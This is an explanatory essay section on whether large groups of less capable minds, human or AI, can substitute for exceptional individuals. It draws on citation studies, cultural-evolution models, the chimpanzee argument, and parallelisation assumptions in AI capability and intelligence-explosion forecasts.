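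The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by examining which earlier work physicists cited. They found that important papers relied mostly on the work of a few eminent physicists, and that even minor papers relied on it disproportionately. They concluded that most physicists contribute little to later discoveries through their research, and suggested that science might progress just as fast with fewer scientists.

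Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* They used papers published in 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences. In every field, highly cited papers referred to earlier highly cited work more heavily than moderately cited papers did. This again favours what they call the Newton hypothesis, the view that progress depends on a few contributors.

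But citations are a poor record of who contributed. MacRoberts and MacRoberts compared papers on the history of genetics with their reference lists and found that the lists covered only about 30 per cent of the earlier work that had evidently influenced the text. In *Testing the Ortega Hypothesis* (1987), they argued that citation counts are therefore unsuitable for testing Ortega's hypothesis. Scientists rarely cite routine methods, instruments, technicians or colleagues who found mistakes in drafts, and these are the contributions the hypothesis is about.

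Citations also tend to go to people who already have them. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968. If two equally able physicists publish equally good papers and one happens to be noticed first, later authors will see that paper in more reference lists and cite it more often. A small initial difference can then grow into a very large one, so citation counts would be highly skewed even if all scientists had the same ability.

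Luck doesn't seem to explain everything, though. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of publications. The researchers could explain the data by treating a paper's impact as luck, which varies from paper to paper, multiplied by a personal factor that stays about the same throughout a career. That factor might be ability, but it could also reflect a good laboratory, a popular field or an established reputation.

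The effects of scientists' deaths provide evidence that depends less on who gets the credit. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) report that after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly early, the quality-adjusted output of their co-authors fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. Exceptional people therefore make their collaborators more productive in ways that others don't easily replace. But an eminent scientist can apparently also keep other people's good ideas out of a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after such deaths, scientists who had not worked with the star published about 8 per cent more in the star's field, and that their new papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

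Independent discoveries are a further reason to doubt that progress depends on particular individuals. In 1922, Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately, including calculus and natural selection. If Newton had never lived, Leibniz would still have published his calculus. This suggests that no one person was necessary, but it doesn't show that average researchers would have developed calculus, since Leibniz was also exceptional.

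"Average" also has an unusual meaning here, because the less eminent physicists in Cole and Cole's study had trained for years and could read the best work in their field, check it and teach it. If Ortega was right, a large number of such people can do without a genius. Less able scientists can still recognise a good idea when somebody explains it, which is also what made discussion work on the selection task. Neither citation counts nor group experiments show what would happen in a group where nobody could do that.

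## Arguments from human ability and their use in AI forecasts

Experiments on human groups usually last about an hour, and citation studies can't separate ability from reputation. Neither tests what may be the greatest strength of human groups, that each generation builds on what earlier ones left behind. Some people argue from this that groups of AI systems will also become far more intelligent than their members. Others point to chimpanzees, whose numbers have never made up for each animal's limited abilities. Forecasters have to take a position on this dispute, often by choosing a single exponent.

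### The argument from culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance to accumulated culture and aren't very capable without it. He imagines dropping fifty office colleagues and fifty capuchin monkeys into an African forest without equipment, and expects more of the monkeys to be alive after two years.

Something similar happened to the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King, who ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared correctly. The explorers ate it without following all the preparation steps. Burke and Wills died, while King joined the Yandruwandha and survived.

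In 2004, Henrich published a mathematical model of how a group accumulates a skill. Everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. The typical copy is worse by an amount α, but the results vary, and β measures how much. A few people do better than the person they copied, by luck or insight. In a group of N people, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

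−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

If α is seven times β, groups of fewer than about 600 people lose the skill over time, while larger groups improve it. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost some techniques, such as making bone tools, after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed that archaeological evidence supports a link between population size and cultural complexity.

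This model doesn't require anyone to be exceptional, so it appeals to people who hope to build strong reasoning from weak learners. But people must be able to tell who is most skilled and learn from them. Identifying the most skilled person is easy in fishing, where everyone can see the catch, but in open-ended research it is the same problem as selecting the best of many answers.

In the model, enlarging the group also brings only small gains. If AI systems copy each other perfectly, so that α is zero, increasing the group from a thousand members to a million less than doubles the improvement in each generation. If the members all try the same thing, β is near zero and extra members add almost nothing.

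Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* why groups of AI systems might accumulate knowledge much faster than people. One system can copy everything another has in memory, and models with the same design can combine what they learn during training. Any output that saves later effort, such as a proof, a program or a page of notes, can help other systems or become training data for the next model.

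Easy sharing may also have a drawback, because machines that can exchange everything may have less need to work out which information matters. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions partly because they can communicate so little at a time.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the strongest claim of this kind in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored some of that knowledge in institutions. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

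They expect the next leap to be social too, with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part and combine the results. Their evidence from AI includes the study of conversation-like reasoning inside single models. They also regard MoltBook as an early glimpse of such a society, although its agents mostly ignored the planted posts.

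Their historical evidence is less one-sided than they suggest. They cite Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis for the link between intelligence and group size, but that hypothesis connects larger groups with larger brains. Human ancestors' brains also roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. Since brains and societies changed together, the record can't show that social change would have been enough by itself.

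Language models also already get much of the benefit of human culture, because they train on its written record. To repeat the human achievement, they would have to add to that record over many generations without people supplying the new ideas.

### The argument from chimpanzees

Chimpanzees live in groups, use tools and learn from one another, but no group of them has begun to do physics. It seems very unlikely that a million of them would do better. On this view, adding more individuals helps only if each has passed some threshold of ability.

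In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that technological civilisation would be impossible without collective intelligence. But he points out that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many distinctively human mental abilities. Ants don't have these abilities, despite living in large, orderly societies, and neither do intensively trained chimpanzees. He also suggests that some problems may be too interconnected to solve piece by piece, and may need concepts too complicated for present-day humans to discover or use.

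Yudkowsky's version is about how brains work. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he notes that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but attributes most of the difference in ability to better mental algorithms. If he is right, four chimpanzees together have roughly as much brain as one person but lack the algorithms that explain most of the difference. His doubts about workers who each live for one day rest on a similar idea.

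Ngo defends collective AI in *AGIs as collectives* but expects a human with a brain twice as large to be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. The parts of one brain develop together and fit each other closely, while two people have to communicate through language, which carries far less information than thought. But he thinks improving how people work together is much easier than improving their brains.

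Ngo doesn't test this comparison. Brain size alone isn't enough, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. For language models, the answer depends on the task, as the comparison of small and large Llama models with equal computation showed.

One reply to the chimpanzee argument is that the threshold may concern learning from others instead of reasoning. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tests involving space, quantities and causes. On social tests, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third. Henrich uses these results to argue that humans' main advantage over other apes is their ability to acquire culture.

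The study weakens the claim that humans first became much better at reasoning and then built a culture. It is still compatible with a threshold in individual ability, because learning from others is also an individual ability. John King survived partly because he could learn from the Yandruwandha, and no chimpanzee could have learned as much from them.

Another reply, from Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a few changes could make their relatives vastly better at it. But AI developers deliberately select for useful abilities at every stage, so a sudden jump between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence that AI will show a similar one.

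Chang (2026) argues in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* that language models already have the necessary raw material and mainly lack a system to direct it. In one of his examples, every leading model he tested answered 11 to "8 − 3" after seeing just two sums that used a minus sign to mean addition. This shows how strongly context controls which of its existing abilities a model uses, but it doesn't show that a model can acquire an ability it lacks.

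Much of the disagreement is therefore about which ability is the threshold. Language models have language and can learn from what people have written, so the chimpanzee comparison doesn't rule out useful groups of them. The comparison has more force if the ability they lack is forming new concepts.

### Could a sealed-off group build new science?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has suggested asking whether a large group of language models, sealed off from people, would build new science, as humans did when they developed mathematics and physics without an outside teacher. If the models kept producing new science for the equivalent of centuries, this would be strong evidence that such groups can do more than apply what they have learned. Nobody seems to have run this test at scale.

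Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as usual, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. They call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. It is based on co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that computation can't discover basic new concepts unless something that experiences the world connects its symbols to physical reality.

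This prediction is untested. No single person in 1650 could have reached general relativity either; it took people more than 250 years and many experiments. A fair test would have to let the models run experiments, keep good results and train new models on them. It should also compare the models with a single agent given the same total budget.

The experiment would also be hard to set up. Far too little text survives from before Newton to train a modern model, and any text generated to fill the gap might contain later ideas. A cut-off of 1900 would provide much more text, but by then physicists had already written down parts of what became special relativity. If the models rediscovered the theory, people would disagree about how much of it the models had invented.

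Researchers also disagree about what counts as new science. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that most earlier AI discoveries solved very hard but well-understood computational problems. A new scientific concept that people could understand from an explanation in words would be more convincing.

AI systems have since produced much more mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts. These results make it hard to claim that models can only repeat what people have worked out. But the systems started with modern mathematics, and producing new proofs from it is easier than developing mathematics from the beginning.

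Genewein and colleagues suggest that a collective could become superintelligent even if the abstraction barrier limits each member. A collective could apply existing concepts faster and more widely than people do, but adding copies would help it overcome the barrier only if its members form new concepts, however rarely.

### A million people with an IQ of 100

People sometimes ask whether a million people with an IQ of 100 could match one Einstein. The question has no definite answer because IQ is a ranking. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about 99.9 per cent of people score below 145. Two people with scores of 100 don't have a combined IQ of 200, and someone who scores 150 isn't one and a half times as good at reasoning as someone who scores 100.

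The comparison also treats a population with average ability as if everyone in it were average. If IQ scores follow a normal curve, a million people chosen at random will include about 1,350 who score above 145 and about 30 who score above 160. The history of human societies is evidence about varied populations like this one, whereas a million copies of one model are more like a million people who all score exactly 100.

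A single score describes an AI system even less well than it describes a person. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to Genewein and colleagues, current models are already superhuman in many respects but aren't general enough to match people overall. Evans and colleagues likewise reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that is above or below the human level.

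Copies of a model also differ from a million people in ways that affect how well they work together. The copies share many mistakes, but each starts with everything the original learned, while people need years of education. Copies can work all 168 hours of a week, about four times as long as someone with a 40-hour job.

Some comparisons with people remain useful if they specify the task. A million people may do as well as a genius on a problem if a few of them would each solve it alone and somebody can recognise the right answer. Comparing working time also makes sense for work that people can divide.

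Specialisation is another human advantage that could carry over to AI. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, even with every relevant book. Many ordinary people therefore contributed to his discovery by doing other work. This is a good argument for giving a capable reasoner helpers, but it doesn't show that the helpers could replace the reasoner.

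### The parallelisation penalty in forecasts

To estimate how much extra copies of an AI would help, forecasters commonly assume that N workers produce output proportional to N^λ, where λ is usually between 0 and 1. Lower values mean a larger parallelisation penalty. With λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in copies gives ten times the output. The penalty arises because people repeat each other's work, spend time coordinating and have to wait for earlier results.

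| λ | Output from 100 times as many workers | Output from a million times as many | Increase in workers needed for 10 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 63 times | 2,200 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 16,000 times | 27 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | 10 times |

The choice of λ matters enormously, but so does the form of the equation. With any λ above zero, output grows without limit as workers are added, so enough mediocre workers can match any genius. The equation assumes that everyone produces the same kind of research in different amounts, and it doesn't account for problems that a worker can't solve. A value of λ estimated from human researchers measures how much competent people duplicate each other's work, so it doesn't apply to workers who can't do the research at all.

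The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It separates the number of workers from their quality, and by default sets λ to about 0.5 for coding work. It then combines coding with computing power to determine how many experiments researchers can run. Coding and computing power can only partly substitute for each other, so adding coders without more computing power helps less and less.

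Suppose coding and computing power start at the same level and have equal weight. With the model's default settings, using a hundred times as many coders with the same computing power would multiply the number of experiments by only 2.9. A million times as many coders would multiply it by about 13, and no number of coders could multiply it by more than about 90.

The model represents quality as research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, which multiplies the value of those experiments. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one who ranks above 99.9 per cent of researchers has 3.7. In the illustration, raising taste from 1 to 3.7 therefore helps more than hiring a hundred times as many coders. Additional copies don't improve taste in this model, so its forecasts depend on the individual systems getting better.

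METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has published a simpler model with 8 parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) attributes the faster AI Futures forecasts, in which superintelligence arrives by about mid-2031, to full automation of coding and superhuman research taste. The simpler model doesn't depend on either, and it predicts slower but still very fast progress. Its median forecast is that AI will automate more than 99 per cent of AI research and development by late 2032, and most of its simulations give 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

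Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They start from a standard economic model in which the improvement in AI algorithms per year is

L^λ × A^(1 − β).

L is the amount of research labour, and A is the efficiency of current algorithms, which is higher when they need less computation to reach a given level of ability. The larger β is, the more quickly further improvements get harder to find.

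A modest change in λ can decide whether the forecast shows an explosion or a slowdown. In a simplified case, AI copies do all the research, their quality stays the same, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If β is 0.7 and λ is 0.5, each tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the growth rate by 37 per cent. If λ is 0.8, it raises the growth rate by 26 per cent.

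In their fuller model, Cunningham and colleagues treat the capabilities of AI systems and the computing power used to run them as separate inputs. If each is much less useful without the other, many weak systems add little. Research could also stall because AI agents can do some parts of it but not others, for example because they lack taste.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each one-point increase raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. The actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. A ten-point increase would multiply productivity by about 4 at the threshold rate and by about 2.4 at the current rate. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

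They also warn that AI may improve at the narrow abilities needed to make algorithms more efficient without improving as much at broader work. A group of weak learners that became excellent at speeding up AI training wouldn't necessarily be good at general reasoning.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts its forecast from much stronger members, AI systems that match top human experts in every part of AI research and development. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) describes how 30,000 such systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, might become 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human.

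Effective compute means computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt thinks a million-fold increase in it might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for making each copy more capable.

With λ = 0.5, using the whole increase for more copies would multiply output by 1,000. Greenblatt's mixture, which has a thousand times as many copies running at four times the speed, would multiply it by only about 126 before counting the copies' higher quality. The mixture is therefore better if the higher quality multiplies output by at least eight. The Forethought forecast puts the gap between the new systems and the top human expert at about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. If a gap the size of the one between top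 and median experts multiplied output by 3.7, as in the AI Futures model, the higher quality would multiply it by about 50.

This calculation is rough, but it shows that the explosion in this forecast depends heavily on better individual systems. The forecast also starts from AI that already matches top experts, so it gives no reason to think that many less capable systems could reach that level by themselves.

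### General intelligence from a patchwork of specialists

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people can routinely do. They argue that it may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone, and call this a patchwork AGI.

Their example is a financial report, the kind of work on which teams with a coordinator gained most in controlled tests. Developers could move in this direction to save money, because a cheap specialist model is often good enough for a job and the best general model is expensive. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills.

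This hypothesis assumes that the agents' skills complement each other and together cover nearly everything people do. Combining the agents then mainly widens the range of tasks the network can do, and this depends on somebody sending each task to the right specialist. The network can't do a task that requires a skill none of the agents has, unless it can break the task into parts they can do.

*Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically for specialists. A single model trained on very different tasks has to compromise between them. In the paper's analysis, its error falls with the number of training examples N roughly as N^(−1/D), where D is the complexity of all the tasks together. For K specialists, the error falls roughly as K × N^(−1/d), where d is the complexity of the hardest single specialty. Since d is much smaller than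 D, the specialists' error becomes much lower than the single model's as N grows.

The advantage may appear only with a lot of data. With D = 20 and d = 5, and ignoring other constants, ten specialists overtake the single model only after about 4.6 million examples. The argument also assumes that the tasks are divided perfectly and that the system almost always picks the right specialist. Finally, it assumes that the single model doesn't exploit the division between tasks, although a large model might learn that division during training.

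Tomašev and colleagues propose a demanding test for whether a network of agents is a patchwork AGI. The network must routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough areas to count as generally intelligent. People may do some narrow or physical tasks for the network, but the agents must set the goals and coordinate the work themselves.

It would count against the hypothesis if one general model acquired all the skills before a network did, and single models have already overtaken record-setting teams within months. It would also count against it if agents failed to find or trust the right specialists, which the silence on MoltBook suggests can happen without a shared task. Tomašev and colleagues add that if connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will emerge later. A better coordinator could instead make it emerge suddenly.

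Genewein and colleagues describe a multi-agent route to superintelligence (ASI) that starts where the patchwork hypothesis ends, with members that are already AGIs. Each member has roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and the group is supposed to become an ASI. They require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so across virtually all areas of human activity.

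They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold per year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run today. A central agent could communicate directly with every member of the group, so it would need fewer layers of management than a human organisation. Research gets harder as a field matures. For example, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But a company could increase its number of artificial researchers 18-fold within hours or weeks.

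Starting more copies of a model is different from adding more kinds of researcher. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to diversity from specialisation. They consider it an open question how much copies of one model can gain from working as a group, even with different instructions. They say that today's AI groups often become more efficient by working in parallel, but that their specialisation is mostly superficial.

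The case for this route would weaken if groups of human-level systems stopped improving beyond a modest size, or improved only on work that is easy to divide. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to believe that millions or billions of very fast AGIs wouldn't amount to a superintelligence. They are probably right about tasks that can be divided among many workers. But their definition of superintelligence also covers problems where a long series of discoveries must come one after another, and where adding more copies doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.
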